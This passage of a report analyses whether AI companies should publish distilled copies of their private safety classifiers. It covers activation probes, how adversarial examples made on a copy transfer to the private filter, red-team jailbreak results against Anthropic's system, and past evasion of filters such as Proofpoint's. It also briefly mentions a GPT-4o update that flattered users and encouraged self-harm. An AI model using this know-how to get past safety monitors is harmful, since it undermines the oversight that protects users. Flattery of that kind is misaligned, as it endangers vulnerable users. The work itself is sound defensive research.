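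There is also a limit to how different two good classifiers can be. Removing the dangerous part of a message should lower both scores, so their gradients have to agree to some extent. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would make the teacher a worse classifier. Ideally, the penalty would remove only the agreement that comes from irrelevant features, such as a disease name, but it reduces all agreement alike.

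### Classifiers that read the protected model's activations

When a chat model processes a message, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results to get a harm score. Someone without the chat model's weights can't compute its activations, so they can't calculate the probe's gradient even with a copy of the probe.

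Probes also need very little computation, because the chat model has already produced the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of one). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

In the 2025 experiments of Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, a probe performed better than a separate classifier that added about 2% to the chat model's computation, but not as well as one that added 9%. Retraining a copy of the chat model's last layer, which added roughly 4%, gave results close to those of a separate classifier that added 25%. The computation figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the real ones confidential. The attacks in the test came from people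 who were trying to fool other classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model that the attacker is manipulating.

Anthropic's later system used a probe to monitor every conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combined its score with that of a separate classifier. The whole system needed 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers.

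Google has deployed probes with Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) compares probes with language models prompted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in very long prompts missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
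| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 33.9% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Simple linear probe | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely changes the result when it sits among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The chosen probe takes the highest score from any window of ten tokens, which solved that problem without training on long prompts. Its overall error rate was close to that of the language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error rate than using either alone, although the margins of error are wide. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce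 the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

A company loses this protection if it publishes the chat model's weights, and can weaken it by how it trains the probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on soft labels from a separate classifier. If a company also used that classifier to train a published student, the probe and the student could share its mistakes. Training the probe on hard labels, which worked about as well, would avoid this.

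### Different blind spots or hidden ones

Keeping the activations secret makes a private classifier harder to study but doesn't guarantee that it catches what the published one misses. Suppose the published classifier misses 10% of harmful prompts and the private one misses 5%. If their errors are unrelated, an attacker who collects 100 harmful prompts that get past the published classifier can expect about 5 to get past the private one. If the published classifier also misses every prompt that the private one misses, the attacker can expect about 50, even though the error rates and the secrecy are the same.

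Some evidence suggests that probes make different mistakes from separate classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how classifiers ranked about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to get past their safeguards. A probe and a separate classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than two separate classifiers did, even though all three had trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers, which used more computation. But two classifiers could rank most exchanges differently and still miss the same few attacks.

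In the Gemini results, which classifier missed more attacks depended on the type of attack. The chosen probe missed 2.4% of a set of publicly known attacks and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%, but the probe missed about twice as many as Flash in conversations with several turns. Reworded attacks were hard for both. The only classifiers that missed fewer than a fifth of them also flagged more than 13% of harmless long prompts.

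Some blind spots come from the training data, and giving a classifier a different representation of the same text can't remove them. If a company's written policy leaves out a subject, its synthetic examples will too, and a probe trained on them will probably miss that subject just as a text classifier does. Giving one classifier more information is more promising. An Anthropic classifier that read each answer together with the question had about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as a pair that read them separately. A company could publish a classifier that scores single messages and keep private one that also uses the rest of the conversation. Some of their errors would differ because the private classifier would have more context.

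### Layers, retraining and rotation

Layers help most when an attack on one doesn't carry over to the next. In Anthropic's production system, the final score for suspicious traffic is

0.55 × probe's logit + 0.45 × classifier's logit

Suppose both logits are 3, the system refuses when their weighted total is above 0, and an attacker uses a published copy to push the classifier's logit down to −3 without affecting the probe. The total is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−3) = 0.30, so the system still refuses. At −4 the total is −0.15 and the attack succeeds. An attacker can therefore defeat a weighted average if they can push one score far enough. The company could limit how much a single logit can change the total, or refuse whenever either score is high, though with more false alarms.

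The closest evidence on how long a defence lasts comes from paid testers who attacked four versions of Anthropic's system. An approach counted as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| Version | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 27 hours on average for the four that worked on all eight questions |
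| One classifier reading both | 226,000 | 2 | 100 hours for the one that worked on all eight |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 33 hours on average |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 30 hours |

The last version had the lowest rate, at 0.005 per thousand attempts. But that rate is based on one discovery, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028, higher than the rate measured for any other version. Experts outside the paid programme also used considerable effort and automated tools to find approaches that worked on all eight questions for the third version. None of the testers is described as having a copy of the classifiers, so a published student model might shorten the search.

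Once the company knows about an attack, it can retrain the private classifier to catch it, but a platform that relies on a published copy stays exposed until it installs an update. Probes are particularly quick to retrain. Kramár and colleagues, for example, trained 100 versions of each design from different random starting points. A company also has to retrain its probe whenever it replaces the chat model, because the new model's activations are different.

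Rotation means replacing the private classifier on a schedule, whether or not anyone has found a weakness. If a working attack takes 30 hours to develop and the attacker works eight hours a day, it is ready on the fourth day. Monthly replacement would leave the attacker about 26 days to use it, and weekly replacement about three. These figures assume the old attack fails on the new version. The image experiments on retraining and transfer suggest that a new version would stop some old attacks but not others. No published study appears to have measured how often old attacks still work after a safety classifier is replaced.

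A calculation by Sitawarin and colleagues suggests that rotating among classifiers shouldn't replace broader training. They trained four image classifiers, each to resist attacks made with a different public model, and worked out the best way to choose among them at random. This gave 73% accuracy against an attacker who also chose well. A single classifier trained against attacks from all four models stayed more than 90% accurate against attacks from each of them.

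Rotating the private classifier would also make an old student less informative over time, as the private classifier diverged from the version used to train that student. Publishing a new student of every version would cancel that benefit, so a company that rotates its private classifier has a reason to update the public one using separate data.

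## How can leakage be measured before release?

A company that has trained both classifiers can measure much of the leak itself by running them on the same inputs. There is no standard procedure for this. The test below is a new combination of metrics from separate studies, and no company appears to have published results from a similar test.

| Measurement | What the company counts | Comparison |
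|---|---|---|
| Usefulness on outside data | Precision and recall on content from other platforms | Public classifiers |
| Fidelity on the teacher's errors | Share of the teacher's mistakes that the student repeats | An independent model |
| Transfer rate | Share of adversarial examples made on the student that fool the teacher | An independent model |
| Membership inference | TPR on the student at an FPR of 0.1% | The 0.1% that guessing would give |

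Releasing a student classifier justifies some leakage only if the student helps platforms, so its usefulness should also be tested, with data from outside the company. Mistral says it held all evaluation samples out of Shieldstral's training. This stops the model from memorising the answers, but held-out samples can still come from the same sources as the training data. The model card, *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, gives an F1 of 88.1% for prompts in the public benchmark WildGuardTest, but on LatchBio's biology tasks the classifier tended to score the threats lower than the legitimate research.

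### Mistakes in common

To measure fidelity on the teacher's errors, the company needs a labelled test set with several hundred of them. Suppose the teacher is right on 95% of 10,000 inputs, which leaves 500 errors, and the student and an independent model are each right on 92%.

| Model | Teacher's 500 errors repeated | Overall fidelity | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 300 (60%) | 93% | 0.43 |
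| Independent model | 150 (30%) | 90% | 0.18 |
| Model with unrelated errors | 40 (8%) | 87.8% | 0 |

The student repeats twice as many of the teacher's mistakes as the independent model, yet their overall fidelity differs by only three points. The last column corrects for the agreement that accurate models reach by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the formula, which comes from earlier work on image classifiers:

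k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the share of inputs on which both models are right or both are wrong. For a yes/no classifier, this equals overall fidelity. The chance level, c_exp, depends only on the two models' accuracies. In the example, it is 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.878.

The company should count missed harmful inputs separately from false alarms, because only the misses help an attacker get harmful content through. It should also expect the baseline to change over time. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If safety classifiers follow the same trend, independent models will reveal more about a private classifier, and a student will add less to what they reveal.

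Measuring how often a copy agrees with the original on ordinary inputs can't replace testing whether adversarial examples made on the copy also fool the original. *Army of Thieves* (2023) describes copies of an image classifier that had high accuracy and agreement with the original but did not capture its decision boundary. Between 52% and 60% of adversarial examples transferred from the copies to the original.

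### Transfer above the independent baseline

Attackers can already make adversarial examples on an independent public classifier, and some of these will fool the teacher. The student's transfer rate therefore overstates how much its release helps attackers, and the company should subtract the public classifier's rate.

The public model used for comparison should be about as accurate as the student. If it were much less accurate, part of the gap in transfer could come from its poor quality rather than from the teacher's influence on the student. If no public model is good enough, the company can train one on public labels. If several are, the company should pick the best surrogate, as an attacker would, using half of the inputs to choose it and the other half to measure transfer.

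The comparison has four steps:

1. Choose harmful inputs that the teacher, the student and the independent model all flag.
2. Make two altered versions of each input, one to fool the student and one to fool the independent model, with the same attack and the same limits on effort and changes.
3. Keep the inputs for which both attacks worked and both versions are still harmful.
4. Run both versions through the teacher at its production threshold.

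In a hypothetical test with 1,000 inputs, suppose 420 of the versions made on the student fool the teacher, against 300 of those made on the independent model. The difference is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary with a different sample of inputs, is

√(0.42 × 0.58 / 1,000 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000) = 0.021

The 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 8 to 16 points. The student clearly helps the attacker, but if attempts succeed independently, it only reduces the average number of failures before the first success from 2.3 to 1.4.

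This formula treats the two sets of altered inputs as unrelated, but each pair starts from the same original. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends also reporting a paired standard error in such cases. Score each pair as d = 1 if only the student's version fools the teacher, −1 if only the independent model's version does, and 0 otherwise. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the paired formula, where d̄ is the average and n the number of pairs:

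SE = √( Σ(d − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

If 170 inputs worked only for the student and 50 only for the independent model, the interval would narrow to about 9 to 15 points.

Near-duplicate inputs make a result less certain than the number of inputs suggests. Suppose the 1,000 inputs were ten rewordings each of 100 messages, and all rewordings of a message succeeded or failed together. The test would contain only 100 independent results, and the unpaired interval would run from about −1 to 25. To account for this, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If the standard error in the example were half what it should be, the correct interval would be about 4 to 20.

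None of these intervals accounts for randomness in training. A second student trained in the same way might have a different transfer rate, so the company should train a few students and a few independent models if possible.

The developer should also decide in advance how large a gap it will accept. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* builds on a method by Kaplan (2026) that sets such limits beforehand and checks the test on cases with a known answer. For a leakage test, two independent models trained in the same way should show almost no gap. A lightly altered copy of the teacher should show a large one, and if it doesn't, the attack is too weak for a small gap to be evidence of low leakage.

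Suppose the company's limit is 5 points. The example fails because its whole interval lies above that limit. A test with 200 inputs and transfer rates of 30% for both models would also fail. Its interval would run from −9 to 9, so the leak could be zero or well over the limit.

### Membership tests on the student

*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the true positive rate at a strict false positive rate, such as 0.1%, as its main audit metric. Measuring this takes many records known to be outside the training set. A 0.1% rate allows ten false positives among 10,000 such records but only one among 1,000, so with the smaller set a single record could change the result.

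The company should test the attack on the student, even if it has already tested the teacher. In one teacher-student pair studied by Cui and colleagues, 16.3% of the test records were members that the attack identified from the student but not from the teacher. The figure is less reliable because the non-members were newer documents, but it is a reason not to assume that testing the teacher will detect leakage from the student.

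A leak can be serious even when the true positive rate (TPR) is low. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, imagine a system that reveals whether one particular person's record was in the training data but protects everyone else's. If the training data contains 10,000 records, exposing that person's adds only 0.01 percentage points to the TPR, even though that person has no privacy.

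Their remedy is to plant canaries, artificial records designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones, and to measure how well the attack works on those alone. They retested five privacy defences with canaries and with attacks adapted to each defence, and found about ten times as much leakage as the original evaluations had reported. For a safety classifier, the canaries could be invented messages with ambiguous content and unusual labels. The company has to plant them before it trains the teacher.

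Aerni and colleagues also compared the five defences with ordinary training plus a little noise, tuned to keep accuracy high. The noise was too weak for a meaningful differential-privacy guarantee, yet none of the defences did as well. A company that relies on distillation to protect its records should therefore check whether training the teacher model with a little noise would protect them better.

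### When nothing gets through

If testers make 300 separate attempts to fool the teacher with examples from the student and all of them fail, the true transfer rate could still be about 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on medical trials, gives the exact upper limit after n trials without an event as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For 300 trials this is 0.99%, and 3/n is a good approximation.

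At a rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts without a success. Near-duplicates also weaken this result. If the 300 attempts were ten rewordings each of 30 messages, and the rewordings of each message either all succeeded or all failed, the limit would be about 10%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for drug research, says that when a study reports zero events, readers should ask how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The 3/n limit addresses only the question about numbers and doesn't cover attacks that nobody tried.

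The amount of leakage a company measures can depend heavily on which methods it tries. Lukas and colleagues tested an older method for making examples meant to fool a model's students but not independent models. Those examples succeeded on 17.6% of students and 16.3% of independent models, a gap of about one point. Their own method produced a gap of up to 43 points. A company that had tried only the older method would have wrongly concluded that distillation passed on almost nothing.

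The company also cannot measure leakage by comparing the released and private classifiers on every input. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks always agree is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Testers who adapt to the defence

Testers should know how the company has tried to protect the teacher and design their attacks accordingly. If the company trained the teacher to resist examples made on the student, rerunning those attacks would show only that the training worked. Attackers can train the student further and attack the result, so testers should do the same.

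Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of steps of further training of an open model may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that most tests of modified open models use further training alone, although attackers can also prune a model's weights, merge it with another model or store its weights at lower precision. It is unclear which of these changes a worst-case test should include.

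The testers also need a limited number of verdicts from the teacher, about as many as an attacker could get from the product before losing their account. The testers should report that number with their results, because a test with 50 verdicts and one with 50,000 measure different risks.

### Who should test, and what to publish

Developers tend to find their own defences stronger than outsiders do. According to Casper and colleagues, research on defences against harmful retraining often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside teams have usually undone the best of these defences within several hundred training steps. Examples and steps aren't quite the same unit, but the gap is large enough to justify using an outside tester.

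An outsider can do most of the work without the teacher's weights. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a US government programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that process images and text. An evaluator could test safety classifiers similarly, keeping the inputs secret and querying the teacher on the company's servers. Platforms are best placed to measure usefulness on their own content. The membership test requires private records and repeated training of the teacher, so company staff would have to run most of it while outsiders check the design.

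There seems to be no published guidance on reporting such results without exposing the teacher. Goel and colleagues want developers to release each model's answer to every test question, which would let anyone calculate error consistency. For a private safety classifier, those answers would reveal which harmful inputs get through. The company could instead publish the gap in transfer rates with its uncertainty interval, the number of inputs, the general type of attack and how much effort the attacker was allowed, and leave the individual verdicts with the evaluator. Results for each category of harm should also stay private if they would show where the teacher is weakest.

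Deciding whether to publish the rates themselves is harder. Attackers who see a figure of 42% learn how often to expect success, but without it readers can't distinguish a rise from 30% to 42% from a rise from 2% to 14%, which would matter much more. A broad range, such as "between 25% and 50%", would be a reasonable compromise.

### What release documents report

The documents for the main open classifiers report only one of the four measurements, usefulness. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares gpt-oss-safeguard's scores with those of the private Safety Reasoner, but gives no figures for fidelity on Safety Reasoner's errors, transfer to it or membership inference. Testing fidelity and transfer would be informative even if Safety Reasoner wasn't used to train the open models, because both tests measure how much one classifier reveals about another.

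Mistral's model card for Shieldstral reports F1 on more than a dozen benchmarks but omits the same three measurements. It warns that disguised text and very long documents can make the classifier less reliable, without saying by how much. The fidelity and transfer tests apply only if Mistral has a private classifier to protect, but a membership test would be possible either way.

OpenAI's card for its abuse-image classifier has sections on offline and online evaluation, partner tests and known limitations, but none of its section titles mentions extraction, transfer or membership inference.

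Tests of open models in general are also sparse. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss included tests of what happens when someone retrains the model for harm. There was no mention for any of the ten of a staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and watches for problems. Casper and colleagues note that developers may have taken precautions they didn't report. Their review leaves out companion safety classifiers, such as Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, so nobody has done a similar count for them.

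Official guidance doesn't yet explain how to measure leakage before release. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial tests of safeguards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge", and NIST's *New Report* warns that common ways of analysing benchmark results may not quantify uncertainty accurately.

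## Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

After a company measures how much its student model leaks, it still has to decide whether publishing the model is worth the leak. Researchers disagree, partly because they have different attackers in mind. Nolan described four of their positions in Fortune in November 2025, soon after OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard.

### The case on each side

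David Krueger expects open weights to make it easier to get past the published classifiers and "other similar safeguards". The claim about published classifiers is hard to dispute, because anyone attacking a platform that uses one can study the filter at leisure. The claim about other safeguards concerns private systems and depends on how well attacks transfer. Nolan adds that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones, so a release could weaken the defences of companies that had no part in it. But every existing open classifier carries some of this risk. In the image experiments, distillation added at most about 8 percentage points to the transfer rate of an ordinary attack.

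Vasilios Mavroudis accepts that attackers may benefit at first, but argues that sharing how a defence works leads in the long run to defences that are hard to get around. He also thinks OpenAI probably sees little risk to its own products, which have other safeguards and staff who keep testing them.

For this to work, the improvements have to reach the platforms that have already downloaded the classifier. Casper and colleagues illustrate how much easier it is to correct a closed model. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month.

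Robert Trager, codirector of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that determined attackers will succeed anyway, so developers may as well have open tools to use against less determined ones. He says he and his colleagues, without looking for one, found a method that got past all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time.

An attacker with a method that good gains almost nothing from a student. Trager's argument is therefore strongest when private defences are weak. Paid testers found only one serious weakness in the latest version of Anthropic's system in 198,000 attempts, and a shortcut would help attackers much more against a defence like that. A company might reasonably publish a student and later refuse to publish its successor because the private classifier has improved. Some attackers also fall between the determined and the casual, and a student could save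 one of them enough work to succeed instead of giving up.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told VentureBeat that any safety standard reflects the values of the organisation that created it and the limits of its models, and that one company's perspective could become entrenched if the whole industry adopted its standard. ROOST emphasises that organisations using gpt-oss-safeguard can apply their own policies instead of OpenAI's. This largely answers the worry about values, but not the one about the models' limits. LatchBio gave gpt-oss-safeguard a written biosecurity policy, and the model still flagged only 24% of the threats.

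Relying on one model is also a security problem. If a thousand platforms use the same classifier, an attack that works on one has a good chance of working on the others, even if their policies and thresholds differ.

ROOST's case for publication starts with the platforms that lack good safety tools. ROOST argues that closed systems concentrate risk, and that researchers and developers can improve safety technology more easily when they can study and modify it. A release mostly benefits the users of those platforms and mostly endangers the people whom the private system protects, so the benefit and the harm are hard to compare even when both sides agree on how large each is.

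### What a student adds to live queries

Anyone with an account can already test inputs on a private classifier by using the product, so the main disagreement is about how much more a student helps them. Testing through the product takes time, often costs money, leaves traces and can get the account closed. An attacker who downloads the student needs only computing time, and the developer can't see the attempts.

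The company also learns from failed attacks on its own system, because it can see what people are trying and use the attempts as training examples. An attacker who fails offline, on the released copy, gives no such warning, and the company may see only the finished attack.

The number of live attempts can be large. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, point out that someone who keeps submitting slightly altered versions of a video will get past a detector that is 99.9% accurate after 1,000 attempts on average. Suppose that a company closes an account after its tenth refusal, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. With invented success rates for attackers who prepare their inputs on a surrogate, the averages are:

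| Attacker's surrogate | Success rate per live attempt | Live attempts needed | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 |
| Independent model, common material | 10% | 10 | 0.5 |
| Student, common material | 15% | 7 | 0.2 |
| Independent model, specialist material | 0.5% | 200 | 19 |
| Student, specialist material | 5% | 20 | 1.5 |

On common material such as insults, an attacker can avoid nearly all account losses by using an independent model, and using the student prevents hardly any more. On specialist material, where public models predict the private one poorly, an attacker with the student loses one or two accounts instead of 19. Krueger and Trager could both be right, about different categories of harm.

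The advantage of working offline mostly disappears if live queries are free, unlimited and anonymous. A company nearly creates those conditions when it offers its private classifier, or a near copy, through an open API that returns scores. The advantage also shrinks for an attacker who can replace accounts as fast as the company closes them, as the campaign against Claude did with about 24,000 accounts. If the private model has leaked, or runs on the user's own device, the attacker can already study it offline and doesn't need a student.

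Access to the weights can make attacks more reliable, even when attackers can make many queries. Digital Trends reports an attack on deepfake detectors that worked more than 99% of the time with access to the detector and 78% of the time without it. The lower figure is for compressed videos, so compression may explain part of the gap.

A company can also make its live responses less informative. Leibowicz and colleagues rank responses by how much an adversary can learn from them. Removing or labelling content immediately reveals the most. Delaying the response reveals less, and acting against an account without identifying the content that triggered the action reveals less still. A chatbot usually has to refuse at once to prevent any harm, so delay is more useful for suspending accounts than for blocking answers.

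### Swire's model of disclosure

The same dispute has a long history in computer security, where many experts distrust secrecy, and in the military, where most rely on it. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to explain how both groups could be right. He classified disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders.

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
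|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military | Information sharing |

Safety classifiers could fall into any of the four cells. A spam filter that resembles dozens of others belongs in the public domain cell, since publishing it changes little. A good harassment classifier would belong in the open-source cell if small platforms need it and independent models already reveal most of what it would. A student of a biological weapons classifier might be closer to the military cell, because few platforms need one and the private version matters a great deal. Abuse-image classifiers help both attackers and defenders, which is an argument for sharing them only with vetted organisations, as OpenAI does.

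Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders more when many of them are outside the organisation, when nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and when nobody has the authority to make them install a better defence. Small online forums fit this description well. A company's private system is closer to the military case, because the company can identify its own engineers and tell them what to install.

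An earlier draft, Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), illustrates the limits of secrecy with a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but anyone who survives can walk around it next time and tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works less well if attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. The defender also learns from attacks and can dig a better pit.

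| Factor | Attacking through the product | Studying the student |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Until the company closes the account | Unlimited |
| Learning from each attempt | A refusal from some part of the system | The student's exact score, but only indirect evidence about the teacher |
| Sharing among attackers | Easy, until the company changes the system | Easy, and everyone has the same copy |
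| Learning by the company | It sees the attempt and can retrain | Nothing, unless someone reports a flaw |

Swire suggests that a defender can make every attack resemble a first attack by filling in old pits and digging new ones at random. Retraining and rotating a private classifier serve the same purpose. A published student would then help attackers only to the extent that the current private classifier still behaves like the version the student learned from.

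His other example is a hidden camera, which a trespasser may walk past without ever noticing, unlike a pit he falls into. A classifier that flags conversations for later review without refusing anything is similar. An attacker can learn very little about such a system from live queries, so a student could be their main source of information. Companies therefore have more reason to keep a silent monitor's students private than those of a filter that visibly refuses.

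Shostack (2004) objected in *Swire on Disclosure* that the amount attackers learn from each attempt is hard to estimate, and that a defender who guesses too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed in a reply. A company with both classifiers is in a better position than most defenders, because it can test before release how often attacks that work on the student also work on the private classifier. It still has to guess how many attempts an attacker will make and how many accounts they can obtain.

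Shostack also suggested that an attacker may need only enough information to start. Swire replied that this would weaken the case for secrecy, because attackers would more often already have what they need. An attacker who needs only one working input may find it with an independent model, even if a student would be a much better guide to the teacher.

Swire's model has no numbers, but a rough calculation shows how two people who accept it could still disagree about publishing. Suppose that a release lets small platforms block 300,000 more abusive messages a year, but also raises the success rate of 1,000 dangerous requests to the private system from 10% to 14%, so 40 more get through. Publication does more good than harm only if those 40 successes are, on average, less than 7,500 times as harmful as one abusive message. The two people would disagree if one expected the 40 successes to produce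 only insults and the other thought that one of them might help someone make a weapon.

### Evidence from software flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software can tell everyone at once (full disclosure) or give the software's maker time to fix it first. Researchers writing for an LSE blog describe a study of 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms. The total number of attacks was about the same either way, but attacks started and ended sooner under full disclosure. The journal article, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), also reports that full disclosure increased the spread of attacks among potential targets and the risk of a first attack.

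These results partly support Mavroudis's view, since attackers gained early and then lost the advantage. But attacks probably ended sooner because firms installed a patch or some other protection. A patch can remove a software flaw completely, while retraining a classifier usually only makes a certain kind of mistake less common. Attacks on a published classifier might therefore start sooner without ending sooner. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* argues more generally that disclosing software flaws often favours defence, but that AI researchers can't assume the same of their own publications.

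### Sharing deepfake detectors

Leibowicz and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to detectors that label media as real or synthetic. They consulted ten people from the media, technology companies, research and human rights work in three workshops. The paper ranks five ways of exposing a detector, from most to least:

1. Anyone can download the trained model.
2. Anyone can query it almost without limit.
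3. Anyone can read the design, but the trained weights are private.
4. Selected users can query it under supervision.
5. One organisation uses it and tells nobody that it exists.

They illustrate the risks with invented characters. A researcher publishes a way to defeat current detectors, and a student builds it into a free video editor to make funny clips. A propagandist and a school bully who could not have done the research can then use the editor. This is a problem for Trager's argument because it shows how the work of a few skilled people can turn less determined users into successful attackers.

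Leibowicz and colleagues argue that too much secrecy is harmful too, because fewer people will study detection and most defenders will fall behind. They recommend "goldilocks exposure", neither too much nor too little. A few trusted organisations would share the strongest detectors. Journalists and civil society groups would use weaker versions, and could pass the most worrying items up to stronger ones. They also warn that organisations in poorer countries may get little access unless someone pays for vetting and training there.

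This plan resembles publishing a student model and keeping the teacher private, except that the weaker detectors would be available only through a monitored service that limits queries, and the operator could withdraw access. Leibowicz and colleagues put downloadable models at the opposite end of their scale and warn that any determined adversary can learn to hide the traces that such a model detects.

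The paper relies on expert judgement and doesn't measure how much each level of exposure helps attackers. Deepfakes are also harder to detect than harmful requests in one respect, because a forger could in theory remove every trace that a detector relies on and the video would still serve its purpose. A harmful request has to keep its harmful meaning, so a good enough classifier always has something to detect.

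Secrecy also doesn't make a weak detector strong. In a competition run by Facebook, one of the best entries was about 83% accurate on videos the company had made for the competition, but only 57% accurate on videos from real users, who hadn't made them to defeat the detectors.

### Four past cases

Companies have released, leaked or lost control of several filters, with these results:

| Filter | What outsiders obtained | What followed | Response |
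|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA (2009) and PDQ (2019) | PhotoDNA through leaks, PDQ as open source | Researchers found different images with nearly the same PhotoDNA hash | Microsoft is discussing the findings with the researchers |
| Proofpoint's email filter (2019–2020) | Scores attached to emails | Researchers built a copy and used it against the live filter | Advice to stop sending scores to outsiders |
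| Apple's NeuralHash (2021) | The algorithm, from users' devices | Outsiders produced two different images with the same hash within weeks of Apple's announcement | A second, secret hash, though Apple later cancelled the system |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter (2022) | A filter with poor documentation and a disguised design | Researchers found that it ignored violence | The researchers called for open, documented filters |

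The clearest example of an attack moving from a copy to a private system involves Proofpoint, an email security company whose software added spam scores to email headers. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) records that an attacker could use those scores to build a copy of the classifier and then write emails that scored better. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers got malicious emails past the live system.

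Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the problem's severity at 3.7 out of 10. The company said that the copied score was an intermediate one that the product didn't use directly to block spam. It said that most customers also ran a newer engine, which updates in real time and separately for each recipient. These details suggest that the attack would have been much less useful against a typical customer, though they don't contradict AVID's account. Proofpoint advised customers to configure their systems so that outsiders wouldn't receive the scores, and said that removing the scores from headers wouldn't make the product less effective.

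Nobody had published Proofpoint's classifier, but its ordinary output revealed enough for outsiders to build a copy offline, so withholding a student would have protected nothing. Proofpoint's newer engine was also a form of rotation, and the company cited it as a reason to think the copy would soon be out of date.

The other filters, except Stable Diffusion's, compute a perceptual hash, a short code that should change little or not at all when someone resizes or compresses an image. A service compares the codes of uploaded images with those of known abuse images. A perceptual hash recognises copies of known images but doesn't judge new ones, so it isn't a safety classifier in the usual sense. Apple (2021) stressed that it hadn't trained NeuralHash on abuse images, so the case has no bearing on leaks of training data.

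Apple's design nevertheless resembled a published classifier backed by a private one. NeuralHash ran on the user's device, where researchers could check that Apple was doing what it claimed. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple's servers would check those images with a second, independent hash before a person looked at them. On 18 August 2021, *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier, 2021) reported that someone had found the algorithm in an existing version of the iPhone's software and that two different images with the same hash already existed. According to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), Apple told reporters that the second hash, whose details were secret, would catch such errors.

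That reply covered only one of the two possible attacks. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* distinguishes forgery, making a harmless image match the database to incriminate someone, from evasion, altering an abuse image so that it no longer matches. The second hash could stop forgery if it was secret and its errors were independent of NeuralHash's, but it couldn't stop evasion, because Apple's servers would never check an image that NeuralHash had missed.

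The same problem arises when a published classifier decides which traffic a private one checks. A company can avoid it by running both classifiers on all traffic. Educated Guesswork also notes that Apple could replace the second hash if someone discovered it, and that replacing software on a billion phones is much harder.

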